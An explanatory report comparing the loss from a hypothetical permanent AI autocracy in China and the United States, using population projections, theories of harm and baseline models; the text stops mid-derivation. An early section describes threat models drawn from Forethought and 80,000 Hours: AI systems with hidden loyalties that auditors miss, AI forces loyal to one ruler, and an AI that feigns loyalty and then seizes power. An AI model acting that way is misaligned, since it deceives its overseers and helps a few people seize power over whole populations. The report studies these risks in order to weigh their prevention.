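# Counterfactual baselines for the loss from a permanent AI autocracy: China and the United States compared

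## Why does the loss from a permanent AI autocracy depend on a comparison?

A permanent AI autocracy is a country ruled by one person or a small group, where advanced AI has made that rule practically irreversible. No such regime exists, and the researchers who study the possibility have mostly asked how one could arise and what might prevent it. How much the people living there would lose is a separate question, and the answer depends on how they would otherwise have lived. Economists measure the damage from a drought against the harvest farmers would have had with normal rain, and by that measure a drought in a desert does no damage. The loss from a permanent AI autocracy is likewise the difference between life under the regime and life in the course of events that would otherwise have happened, which is called the baseline.

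### The two cases

In the Chinese case, the Chinese Communist Party, which has governed China since 1949, uses AI to make its rule permanent. This requires no overthrow, because the Party already controls the army, the police, the courts and the press. It only closes off the ways it might one day lose them.

In the American case, a small group ends democracy and then makes its own rule permanent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen and names the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt it. A president could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems that obey the president alone. The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty that auditors fail to find, and the government could then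 deploy them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove that protection, even if only some were replaced, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country when the rest of the army stood aside.

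"Entrenchment" here means the event that turns a country's present regime, or a new one that seizes power, into a permanent AI autocracy. The comparison counts only the losses of people who live in that country. Forethought warns, however, that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could give its leaders effective control of the rest of the world. In that case, the loss would fall on some eight billion people wherever the coup began, and the difference in population between China and the United States would hardly matter.

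### How AI could make a regime permanent

No autocracy has so far proved permanent. In an article on "stable totalitarianism", the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours attributes the fall of past totalitarian regimes to war, resistance at home and the deaths of their leaders. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for twelve. The Kim dynasty has lasted unusually long, and had ruled North Korea for 76 years when the article appeared. Forethought's work on coups adds that every ruler has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could in principle remove each of these limits.

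A dictator could try to make his aims outlast his death by giving an AI system control of the state's weapons and surveillance and instructing it to pursue those aims indefinitely. 80,000 Hours suggests that digital error correction could keep the aims from drifting. A leader's death threatens a ruling party less than it threatens a personal dictatorship. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, outlived Mao Zedong. But within a few years of his death, his successors had reversed much of his economic policy. An AI system that held policy constant would prevent that kind of change too.

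Revolts work because people can withhold their labor or threaten force. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that once machines do the work and the fighting, a general strike would stop nothing and a crowd could not match the state's force. The risk that people will defect rather than carry out illegal or unethical orders has also been an important check on rulers, and an AI workforce trained to obey one person would remove it. Forethought adds that the new ruler could then replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

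Foreign pressure is harder to eliminate. It would end if one power dominated the whole world, but in the two cases here the other great power remains. The regime would then need defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is so much easier than taking it that no outsider can dislodge a determined government. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the world after human-level AI might be defence-dominant indefinitely. However, the route it singles out is the settlement of other star systems, which would do little to protect a regime from a rival on the same planet. Nuclear weapons already deter an invasion of either country, but it is much less clear whether they would also protect a regime against decades of sabotage, cyberattack and economic isolation.

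There are other reasons to doubt that a would-be permanent dictator would succeed. AI could also help a resistance movement share information. AI progress may spread too evenly for any group to get far enough ahead. An AI system that only pretended to be loyal might seize power from the ruler it had installed, which would be a different kind of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at 5%, given that the technology allows it and that someone tries, and stresses how uncertain this number is.

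The rest of this report assumes that the autocracy is permanent and does not try to prove it. "Permanent" means that no force inside or outside the country has a realistic chance of ending the regime. It does not mean that the regime lasts literally forever, because then the loss would be infinite in both countries and there would be nothing to compare.

### Counting people and years

The usual unit for a loss that falls on many people over a long time is the person-year, which is one person living for one year. A country of 349 million people lives through 3.49 billion person-years in a decade. Person-years measure only how much life the regime affects, so calculating the loss requires multiplying them by how much worse each year is than it would otherwise have been.

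The other tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a country of 100 million people has a 30% chance of spending the next century as a democracy and a 70% chance of spending it as an autocracy, its expected number of democratic person-years is 0.3 × 100 million × 100, or 3 billion. The true number will be either 10 billion or zero, but 3 billion is still a reasonable measure of what the country's people stand to lose if someone closes off the democratic future today. Some philosophers object that a 30% chance of 10 billion is not equivalent to a guaranteed 3 billion, since a cautious person may prefer the guarantee. The method has the advantage of specifying exactly how the probabilities affect the total.

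A calculation about entrenchment can include both the probability that entrenchment happens and the probabilities of what might have happened instead, which are easy to confuse. Even if we assume for the sake of argument that entrenchment is certain, we still need the second set of probabilities, because nobody knows what China or the United States would have become without it.

Population figures are far easier to find. The standard source is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*. A web page that restates its figures, *Population Projections by Country to 2100*, gives 1,412.9 million people for China in 2026 and 349.0 million for the United States, a ratio of 4.05 to 1. If entrenchment harmed each person equally in both countries, each year of it would do about four times as much damage in China.

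The margin shrinks with time. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* has China's population peaking in 2021 and then falling by more than half before the end of the century, while the American population keeps growing:

| Year (1 January) | China (millions) | United States (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,420.9 | 344.5 | 4.1 |
| 2054 | 1,221.0 | 383.8 | 3.2 |
| 2100 | 638.7 | 421.0 | 1.5 |

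Drawing straight lines between those dates gives roughly 82 billion person-years for China from 2024 to 2100 and 29 billion for the United States, a ratio of 2.8. A permanent regime would have most of its person-years after 2100, where these projections stop. If both populations kept changing at their average rates for 2054 to 2100 (a fall of about 1.4% a year in China and a rise of 0.2% in the United States), the American population would become the larger in the 2120s. This extrapolation is a poor forecast, but it shows that "four times as many people" describes the present, and that a ranking based on that ratio depends on the early decades.

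The population projections also rest on assumptions that might not hold under entrenchment. The United Nations assumes that birth rates will recover slightly in many low-fertility countries, and expects immigration to drive most American population growth to 2100. An autocratic United States might attract or admit fewer immigrants. A regime that no longer needed workers or taxpayers might not care how many children people had, or might care a great deal. The simplest solution is to assume the same population with and without entrenchment, so that the loss reflects how people live, not how many there are.

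### The puzzle, and three questions inside it

The headcount ranking seems wrong to treat a year under entrenched rule as an equal loss for everyone. Chinese citizens today cannot vote the Communist Party out of office, and the Party censors what they read and punishes open opposition. Americans can vote their government out and say what they like about it. Entrenchment would take these freedoms from Americans, but it seems to take much less from Chinese citizens, who already lack them. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so the American case is worse if the average American loses more than about four times as much as the average Chinese citizen.

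If permanent rule by the Party would be exactly as good or bad to live under as its rule is now, and if the present is the right comparison, then the loss per person is zero, and so is the total for 1.4 billion people. The same reasoning therefore implies that nothing would be lost by condemning a sixth of humanity and all their descendants to autocracy. Most people will suspect that this leaves something out. One possible omission is the chance of future change, since the grandchildren of citizens who have no free elections today might have had them. Another is that an entrenched regime might be considerably worse than today's, because rulers who depend on nobody have less reason to treat anybody well. We need evidence to judge how much either point matters, and the intuition that "China is already authoritarian" does not provide it.

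Part of the trouble is that people who argue about this often have different questions in mind.

One question is how likely entrenchment is. There is some reason to think it likelier in China, because in the United States someone would have to seize power before anyone could make that power permanent. But the United States has many of the leading AI companies, whose executives are among Forethought's main suspects for such a seizure. Numerical estimates are few and rough, and they are rarely for the event in question. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, but it defines totalitarianism as requiring the population's complete subservience to the state, and a permanent AI autocracy could fall well short of that. The same article reports the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate of 5%, which is for a totalitarian *world* government that arises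 in the next thousand years and lasts for at least a thousand more.

80,000 Hours separately considers how bad life under such a regime would be. It fears tyranny, partly because people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits and partly because nothing would restrain them afterwards. It also gives a hopeful case, in which AI might make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, rulers who could not lose power would have no rational need to torture dissidents, and the people who end up on top might mean well. 80,000 Hours does not find these points very persuasive, but it thinks they are plausible enough to weigh.

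The loss from a permanent AI autocracy depends on how good life would have been without it, as well as on how bad the regime is. Suppose a year of life is scored from 0 to 10, and a permanent AI autocracy would score 2 in either country. If people in one country would otherwise have had years worth 3, and people in the other years worth 8, the first group loses 1 point a year and the second loses 6, even though the regimes are equally bad. A harsher regime can even cause a smaller loss. A tyranny worth 1 that replaces a life worth 3 takes away 2 points a year, while a comfortable dictatorship worth 4 that replaces a life worth 8 takes away 4.

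Some apparent disagreements about facts disappear when these questions are kept separate. Someone who calls a permanent Communist Party regime a horror is talking about badness. Someone who replies that it would change little for the Chinese is talking about loss, and both could be right. A third person who says that American institutions are too strong for a coup is talking about likelihood. A government or charity deciding where to spend its money needs all of these answers, because the expected damage is the chance of entrenchment multiplied by the loss if it happens.

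The loss from a permanent AI autocracy depends on a comparison between life under the entrenched regime, which people can at least try to imagine, and life in the same country without it, which nobody will ever see. That unseen alternative could be a continuation of the present type of regime, the average of the paths the country might have taken, the best future within its reach, or the conditions its people were entitled to all along.

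## Compared with what: which baselines are available, and what speaks for each?

The simplest baseline, the frozen baseline, assumes that without entrenchment China would have stayed an ordinary autocracy and the United States a democracy. Let D be the value of one person-year under democracy, A its value under ordinary autocracy, and L its value under a permanent AI autocracy. The loss per person-year is then A − L in China and D − L in the United States. Suppose, on the same scale of 0 to 10, that D is 8, A is 3 and L is 2. Each Chinese citizen would lose 1 point a year and each American 6.

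The frozen baseline uses how people live in both countries today, which researchers can observe, so they don't have to guess who will govern China in 2090. It is usually a good forecast over a few years, because countries seldom change their type of regime from one year to the next, but it is a poor one over the life of a permanent regime. Two hundred years ago, an emperor ruled China and most American adults could not vote.

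The expected-path baseline drops the assumption that nothing changes and averages all the ways the country might develop without entrenchment, weighted by probability. If China would spend 30% of its future person-years as a democracy and the rest as an ordinary autocracy, its average year would be worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.5. If the United States would spend 90% of its person-years as a democracy, its average year would be worth 7.5. The losses are then 2.5 points in China and 5.5 in the United States. They are closer together than before because this baseline gives Chinese citizens some chance of becoming free and Americans some chance of losing their freedom even without entrenchment. A fuller version would include civil wars, foreign occupations and tyrannies that eventually fall. The drawback of this baseline is that someone has to estimate the probabilities.

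The potential baseline is the best future that the country could realistically have reached. China could have become a rich democracy, and the United States could have governed itself better than it does now. If that best future is worth 9 in both countries, people in each lose 7 points a year. One reason to use this baseline is that a country's prospects depend partly on what people do. A low chance of democracy may be a reason to work harder for it, in which case it would be strange to discount most of its value in advance. On the other hand, the owner of a stolen lottery ticket has lost a small chance of the jackpot and cannot reasonably claim the jackpot itself.

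The moral baseline is the set of conditions to which people are entitled, whether or not they would have received them. Suppose that everyone is entitled to basic rights and a real say in who governs, and that a life with both is worth 7. The loss is then 5 points a year in both countries. It could differ only if Chinese people were entitled to less than Americans, which few people would defend. This baseline requires no forecast, but it requires agreement on what governments owe people. It also ignores some losses, since an American whose life went from 8 to 7 would still have everything they are entitled to.

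| Baseline | Loss per person-year in China | Loss per person-year in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 3 − 2 = 1 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Expected-path | 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 | 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 |
| Potential | 9 − 2 = 7 | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Moral | 7 − 2 = 5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

These scores are made up, and the table leaves out each country's population. Still, the American loss stays between 5 and 7 across the baselines, while the Chinese loss ranges from 1 to 7, so the choice of baseline matters mostly for China.

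### Worse off than before, or worse off than otherwise?

Philosophers face a similar choice when they define harm, usually with a single victim in mind. On the temporal account, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they were before. *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends a version that also requires the event to cause the change for the worse. This account would explain why entrenchment in China can look harmless. If a woman in Shanghai lives next year exactly as she lived last year, she is no worse off.

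The temporal account and the frozen baseline often give the same answer, but for different reasons. The temporal account compares people's lives with their own actual past, while the frozen baseline compares them with a forecast that the present would have continued, which can be wrong. Suppose someone cuts off a patient's treatment halfway through a recovery. On the temporal account, this does no harm because the patient is no worse off than the day before. The frozen baseline gives the same result, but only because it rests on the false prediction that the patient would have stayed half-recovered even with treatment.

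A further problem for the temporal account is that most people who would live under a permanent regime would be born after it began. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, someone who does not yet exist has no earlier level of well-being to fall from.

The main rival is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms people overall if their lives go worse than they would have gone without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends it with an example in which Batman has bought golf clubs as a present for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin is no worse off than before, but Hanna thinks the Joker has harmed him, if only a little, by preventing a benefit he would have received.

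People can lose a democratic future without ever having had it, and it is a much larger benefit than a set of golf clubs. How much they lose depends on how likely they were to get it. Hanna accepts that if a giver was never likely to go through with a gift, keeping it may do no harm, because the recipient would probably have gone without it anyway. Similarly, if China was never going to become freer, entrenchment takes away only the difference between A and L.

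Critics of the counterfactual account often raise preemption, in which one cause of a bad outcome acts before another can. Suppose an assassin poisons a politician an hour before a bomb would have killed her. The poison makes her life hardly any worse than it would otherwise have been, yet it sounds absurd to say that the assassin has hardly harmed her. Hanna replies that overall harm, which concerns how well a life goes as a whole, differs from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. The poisoning can be a *pro tanto* harm even if it makes little difference overall. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale for a country that another group would have locked in anyway.

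There may also be no fact about what would otherwise have happened. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, describe a driver, Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to decide which way to turn. If she turns right, she will very likely find treasure, and the rest of her life will be worth 5. If she turns left, a gang will very likely enslave her, and it will be worth −5. She dies before she reaches the junction. There is no fact about how the coin would have landed, and so none about whether her death was bad for her.

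Pitcovski and Peet accept that result. They are more worried that the laws of nature may involve chance, because then the closest alternatives to any event will include a few bizarre ones. Suppose a person died at 20. If she had survived, the rest of her life might have been worth 2, 4 or 6. But in one bizarre alternative, a random quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant agony, and the rest of her life is worth −10. If every close alternative counts, her early death was anywhere between 6 points bad for her and 10 points good for her, so we can't say that it was definitely bad.

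Pitcovski and Peet show that the obvious repair, ignoring bizarre alternatives, causes problems when what actually happens is bizarre. Their character Buster has a life not worth living and jumps from a cliff, but a passer-by pulls him back. A random event in an onlooking billionaire's brain then causes the billionaire to give him ten billion dollars, and Buster lives splendidly. The rescue benefited him. But most versions of the repaired account imply that falling to his death would have benefited him too, because in nearly all the ordinary alternatives to that fall, a rescue leads only to more misery. It seems odd that both the rescue and its failure would be good for him.

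LSE's Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, not just special ones, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been better off.

A country's future resembles Ruth's drive through the woods. Without entrenchment, China might democratise, stay as it is or break apart, and there is probably no fact about which would happen. The expected-path baseline doesn't need one. If Ruth's coin is fair, the expected value of the rest of her life is half of 5 plus half of −5, or zero. A freak event with a chance of one in a trillion hardly affects such an average. The drawback is that we can use the average to tell a particular Chinese citizen only what chance she had of being free, not that she would have been free.

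### People who would never have existed

The counterfactual account has its own difficulty with people born after entrenchment. Large political changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erasmus, the European student exchange programme, which may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would otherwise not have existed. A change of regime would surely affect more births. Within a few generations, almost everyone in the country would owe their existence to the takeover. If their lives were worth living, they could hardly complain that they would have been better off without it.

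Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Taken at face value, it implies that a permanent regime causes a loss only to people who were alive when it began. This is true in both countries, so it gives no reason to think the American case is worse.

One answer is to compare how well people live, even if they are different people. If 300 million Americans live badly in 2150 when 300 million other Americans would have lived well, the country's future is worse even though no individual could have had both lives. Counting person-years already works this way. The expected-path baseline can therefore measure a country's loss over centuries, but not always a harm to each person in it.

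Another answer is to define harm by a threshold. On this account, an act can harm people by bringing them into existence in conditions worse than those they ought to have, even if they could not have existed in better ones. This is the moral baseline applied to a single person. It gives a child who grows up under a permanent autocracy a complaint against those who created the autocracy. But a threshold can't be the only measure, because it misses some harms. In the encyclopedia's example, a thief takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage. The owner remains far above any plausible threshold, yet the thief has clearly harmed him. The encyclopedia therefore discusses an account on which an act can harm people either by leaving them worse off than they would have been or by leaving them below the threshold. The generation of Americans alive at a takeover would be harmed in both ways.

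### Pogge and Risse on what people are owed

The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Mathias Risse disagreed about baselines in a debate over global poverty. Pogge argues that citizens of rich countries harm the world's poor by imposing international rules that foreseeably keep them poor. Risse replies in *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* that whether the poor are harmed depends on the baseline, and he tries three.

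Risse argues that the poor have gained enormously compared with the past. In 1820, 75% of the world's people lived on less than a dollar a day, and by the time he wrote only slightly more than 20% did. Critics would prefer to compare the present with a world that Europeans had never conquered. Risse thinks "we must plead complete ignorance" about such a world, because its history would have depended on the choices of people who never lived and on inventions that nobody made. Researchers can estimate how Poland would have fared outside the European Union by looking at similar countries, but they have no second world to compare with this one. Risse also considers a fair distribution of resources as a benchmark, but objects that falling short of it shows only that things are not as they should be, not who is to blame.

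Pogge, in *Baselines for Determining Harm*, uses a just set of global institutions as his benchmark. He requires only that institutions fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible, a standard low enough for nearly everyone to accept. He then imagines a world as unequal as ours whose inhabitants have just come into existence. The rich take 80% of the world's income, when taking 79% would leave the poor with enough to live on securely. Hardly anyone would defend the rich for keeping that last 1%. Pogge argues that giving this world a history, even one of progress, does not strengthen their claim. Slaves in the United States would have had the same claim to freedom in 1845 even if they had been eating better and suffering fewer whippings by then.

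A defender of the Chinese Communist Party could make the historical argument, since Chinese people are far richer than they were when Mao died. Pogge's example shows why that would not establish the Party's right to deny a citizen a vote, let alone her great-grandchildren. The example is an equally strong objection to the suggestion that people who have never had a vote are entitled to less than people who have.

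Risse's doubts weaken the expected-path baseline more, because a century of Chinese politics also depends on people who do not yet exist. But China is one of nearly two hundred countries, so researchers can count how often other autocracies have become democracies, much as they can compare Poland with its neighbours. Such comparisons leave wide uncertainty, especially because China has so few close parallels, but they are better than complete ignorance. The moral baseline also needs some counterfactuals. Pogge has to show that better institutions were feasible, because no one can be obliged to provide the impossible.

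### Is the loss one of potential or of expected value?

Researchers who study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction and other events about as bad, have had to measure the loss from a permanent dictatorship directly, because it is one of their standard examples. A dictatorship confined to one country might not qualify, but their ways of measuring the loss also work for a single country.

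Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk includes "the permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. Toby Ord (2020) similarly defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already described a problem with defining catastrophe by lost potential in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does eventually escape, it has not permanently lost its potential, so it is unclear whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, even though everyone had the same reasons to prevent it whether or not humanity later escaped.

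Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. If the regime takes over and the last hope of escape later disappears, both events are existential catastrophes, because each removes most of the remaining expected value. They add that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic future it could reach, so even failing to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. The potential baseline has the same feature, since China would also fall far short of its potential if it remained an ordinary autocracy for centuries without help from AI.

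In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers three meanings of "potential" and concludes that it is best understood simply as expected value. The first alternative is the value of the best future that is still possible. Almost nothing is strictly impossible, so a dictatorship that people had a 1% chance of overthrowing would not reduce potential in this sense. The second is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This reading excludes the cases that cause concern, because permanent dictatorships are among the things that happen when people act badly.

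The definition of the potential baseline relies on the word "realistically", and whether a democratic China is realistic depends on how probable it is. If a 2% chance is too small to count and a 20% chance is large enough, there must be a cutoff between them, and a small change in the estimate near that cutoff can add the best future to the baseline or remove it entirely. The expected-path baseline avoids this jump by weighting each future by its probability.

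Greaves's definition can be written as a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_C > α × (E − E_X)

Here E is the expected value of humanity's future on the evidence available before C, E_C is its expected value supposing C happens, and E_X is its expected value supposing humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The left side is the value that C removes. The right side is a large fraction, α, of the value that extinction would remove. Greaves suggests that α might be 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She also prefers to require that the loss be permanent.

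The meaning of "on the supposition that C happens" affects which events count as existential catastrophes. Greaves illustrates this with a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement hopes to overthrow it within a lifetime. In fact AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. If everyone else eventually found out, their expectations would collapse. So if the formula measured the effect of *learning* that something had happened, the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe. Intuitively, however, the catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery only informed people of it.

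Greaves therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which counts what an event causes but not what it merely reveals. Imaging on the discovery means taking each possible world and making the smallest change that brings the discovery about. Where the regime is permanent, people come to know it, and where it is vulnerable, they get misleading evidence that it is permanent. The probability that the regime is permanent stays the same, so the discovery itself causes no loss. Imaging on the takeover does lower expected value, because the takeover causes the permanence.

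The distinction could matter in China, where nobody would have to seize power by force. The Party could automate the army and the police over several years, and outsiders might recognise the result only when a crisis that would once have threatened the regime failed to do so. The loss would date from the automation, so anyone who waited for proof would date it years too late.

### Why an expected catastrophe looks smaller

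Greaves's formula starts from what people expect before the event, and they may already expect the event itself. Suppose there is a probability q that a country will become a permanent AI autocracy. Let W be the average value of a person-year there without entrenchment, and L its value with entrenchment, as before. The expected value beforehand is (1 − q)W + qL. If entrenchment happens, the value is L. The drop is therefore

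(1 − q)W + qL − L = (1 − q)(W − L)

If the gap between W and L is 100, the measured drop is 90 when q is 0.1 and 40 when q is 0.6. The two futures are the same in both cases, but the drop is smaller in the second because people already expected less.

This can even change whether an event counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, W is 105, L is 5, and α is 90%. When q is 0.1, the expected value beforehand is 95, and entrenchment removes 90 of it, or about 95%. When q is 0.6, the expected value beforehand is 45, and entrenchment removes 40, or about 89%, so the same regime now narrowly misses the 90% threshold. Greaves notes that when a bad outcome is already close to certain, its arrival changes little, and avoiding it would count as an enormous piece of good luck. At q = 0.6, entrenchment lowers the expected value by 40 and avoiding it raises the expected value by 60,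 so the difference between the two outcomes is still 100.

At q = 1 the drop disappears. Greaves discusses this limit as a problem about old catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the probabilities of 2023 already include it, so supposing that it happened changes nothing. This seems to imply that the dictatorship was no catastrophe. Greaves suggests that the right probabilities are those from before it began. She compares the puzzle to a familiar one about scientific evidence, in which a fact that scientists already know seems unable to support a new theory, although it plainly can.

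Using earlier probabilities helps only if the catastrophe came as a surprise. Multiplying the chance of entrenchment, q, by the measured drop to get the expected damage also counts q twice, since the measured drop already depends on q. With a gap of 100, a 10% chance of entrenchment would give 0.1 × 90 = 9 and a 90% chance would give 0.9 × 10 = 9, when the correct figures are 10 and 90. If entrenchment were more likely in China than in the United States, this mistake would understate the expected damage more for China.

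The expected-path baseline avoids this problem by averaging only over futures without entrenchment, so it gives the full gap, W − L, whatever the value of q.

### Do people who are already oppressed count for less?

The frozen baseline has an ugly implication. On this baseline, the lower A is, the less the people of an autocracy have left to lose, so the Party could reduce the recorded loss from entrenchment by treating people worse beforehand. A charity that followed the numbers would protect people who are free and neglect people who are not, and the neglected people could fairly object that it was treating their oppression as a reason to help them less.

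A defender of the frozen baseline can answer that measuring a change is different from judging a regime. If a flood destroys a mansion and a shack, the insurer pays more for the mansion, but this doesn't mean that the shack was good enough to live in or that its owner matters less. The distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the shack's owner would still have a grievance if the town used the insurer's figures to decide which houses deserved a flood wall.

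The frozen baseline leaves out part of what Chinese people would lose, the chance of becoming free later. Suppose a judge changes a prisoner's sentence from ten years to life. The next day in the cell is the same, but the prisoner has lost the prospect of release, which did most to make the sentence bearable. In the example with a 30% democratic share, counting the chance of freedom raises the Chinese loss from 1 point a year to 2.5.

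The discount does not entirely disappear, because repression can also make future freedom less likely. Suppose the Party crushes the remaining opposition and the democratic share falls from 30% to 10%. The average year without entrenchment is then worth 3.5 instead of 4.5, and the loss from entrenchment falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The crackdown caused the other 1-point loss. Like the two catastrophes that Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe, a crackdown and a later entrenchment each remove part of what people could have expected. The 1.5 therefore understates what the Party has taken from them in total, but it is the right figure for what preventing entrenchment after the crackdown would save.

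Prioritarians would go further and give the Chinese loss extra weight, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, a point counts for more when it goes to someone at 3 than to someone at 8. A simple way to express this is to take the square root of each score before comparing them. A fall from 3 to 2 then counts as 0.32 and a fall from 8 to 2 as 1.41, so the American loss per person shrinks from 6 times the Chinese loss to about 4.4 times.

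However, giving priority to the worse off cannot reverse the order if the two regimes are equally bad. An American who falls from 8 to 2 loses everything a Chinese citizen loses in falling from 3 to 2, plus the fall from 8 to 3. Extra weight also makes no difference to someone who loses nothing. Prioritarians have a stronger case if they consider whole lives. A Chinese citizen who has already lived under autocracy for decades has had a worse life so far than an American of the same age, and so may have a stronger claim to help. But this applies mainly to people alive when entrenchment begins, who would account for a small part of a very long loss.

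### Choosing what to prevent and assigning blame

A government or charity deciding what to prevent needs to know what its efforts would change. If a programme reduces the chance of entrenchment by one percentage point, its expected benefit is 1% of the difference between the future with entrenchment and the future without it. The expected-path baseline measures that difference. The frozen baseline can replace it for comparisons over a few years, or when estimates of political change are too poor to use.

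The moral and potential baselines are misleading for this purpose, because preventing entrenchment does not give people everything they deserve or everything they might have achieved. In the table, the loss in China is 5 points on the moral baseline. But preventing entrenchment there would only put Chinese people on the expected path, which is 2.5 points better than the permanent regime. The other 2.5 points would require democratic reform, so a charity that credited them to preventing entrenchment would overstate the benefit of that work. It might also decide to support reform.

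Hanna argues that people often confuse how much harm an act does with how wrong it is. A boulder does the same harm whether it falls or is pushed, but someone is to blame only if it was pushed. We need the moral baseline to judge whether rulers have wronged their people, because it specifies what the rulers owed them. Risse's objection still applies, since a shortfall alone does not identify who caused it, but in these two cases the culprits are fairly easy to identify. The American plotters would have taken away rights that people already had. The leaders of the Chinese Communist Party would have made permanent a denial of rights for which they were already responsible, and their earlier repression would not excuse them.

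## How does the baseline change the ranking of China and the United States?

The comparison of baselines left out population, which can be included by multiplying the loss per person by the number of people. Suppose a person-year is worth 1 under democracy (D), 0.5 under ordinary autocracy (A) and 0.4 under a permanent AI autocracy (L), and that China has 1.4 billion people and the United States 0.34 billion. The populations are close to today's, but the person-year values are illustrative because there is little evidence for them. The gap between D and A is five times the gap between A and L, as it was with the earlier scores of 8, 3 and 2.

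### The ranking if neither regime changes

On the frozen baseline, each year of entrenchment costs

China: 1.4 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.14

United States: 0.34 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.204

in billions of units, where one unit is the value of one person-year of democratic life. The American loss is almost half as large again as the Chinese loss, although China has four times as many people. The frozen baseline therefore reverses the headcount ranking.

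It does not do so for every set of values. The American loss is larger only if

0.34 × (D − L) > 1.4 × (A − L)

which means that A − L must be less than 0.34/1.4, or about 24%, of D − L. In the example it is 17%. A somewhat harsher regime would break the condition. If D and A stay the same and L falls to 0.34, the two countries lose about the same amount, and if L falls to 0.3, China loses 0.28 and the United States 0.238. Lowering L costs each person in either country the same extra amount, and China has more people to bear it.

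The condition can also be stated as a comparison of two declines, the first from democracy to ordinary autocracy and the second from ordinary autocracy to entrenched rule. The United States ranks first if the second decline is less than about a third as large as the first. The argument that China is already authoritarian therefore puts the United States first only if living under permanent AI rule would not be much worse than living under the Party now.

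### Letting the regimes change

The expected-path baseline requires a forecast of how each country would have been governed. The simplest useful forecast has two states, democracy and autocracy, and two transition rates. The rate λ (lambda) is the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and μ (mu) is the yearly chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy. The example uses λ = 0.01 (1%) and μ = 0.005 (0.5%).

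These rates are also illustrative, but they are of the right order of magnitude for countries in general. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the ‘end of history’ through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, fitted a more detailed model of this kind to yearly ratings of 193 countries from 1800 to 2018. In simulations of the fitted model, the median full autocracy took 69 years to become at least partly democratic, and the median full democracy took 244 years to become autocratic. Constant yearly rates of about 0.010 and 0.003 would produce the same medians. China and the United States may not resemble the average country.

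Let p(t) be the probability that a country would be a democracy t years from now without entrenchment. It rises when autocracies democratise, which happens at rate λ in the 1 − p of cases where the country is an autocracy. It falls at rate μ in the p of cases where the country is a democracy. The change per year is therefore

dp/dt = λ(1 − p) − μp = λ − sp, where s = λ + μ

The two flows balance when p = λ/s. This is the long-run democratic share, the fraction of a very long period that the country would spend as a democracy. Here it is 0.01/0.015, or two thirds. A country that starts above or below this level drifts towards it, and the remaining distance shrinks at rate s:

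p(t) = λ/s + (p(0) − λ/s) × e^(−st)

China starts as an autocracy, so p(0) = 0. The United States starts as a democracy, so p(0) = 1. This gives

China: p(t) = (λ/s) × (1 − e^(−st))

United States: p(t) = λ/s + (μ/s) × e^(−st)

After 50 years, China has a 35% chance of being a democracy and the United States an 82% chance. After 100 years, the chances are 52% and 74%. The gap between the two countries after t years is exactly e^(−st), because λ/s and μ/s add up to 1. At these rates, the gap halves every 46 years.

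The two countries converge because the model gives them the same transition rates and only their starting points differ. The model is also "memoryless", so the chance of a transition depends on the present regime and not on how long it has lasted or what came before. Klimm compared memoryless models with ones that used up to seven years of a country's history, and the memoryless version described the data best.

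### How the loss grows over time

The expected loss to one person in year t is the value of an average year without entrenchment, minus L. That is

(A − L) + (D − A) × p(t)

A Chinese citizen loses A − L for certain, because even an ordinary autocracy would have been better than an entrenched one, and also loses a growing chance of living in a democracy. The same formula covers Americans, whose chance of living in a democracy starts at 1 and slowly falls. The first term cancels when we subtract one country's loss from the other's, so an American loses (D − A)e^(−st) more than a Chinese citizen in year t. Adding this up over T years gives the gap in loss per person:

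(D − A) × (1 − e^(−sT))/s

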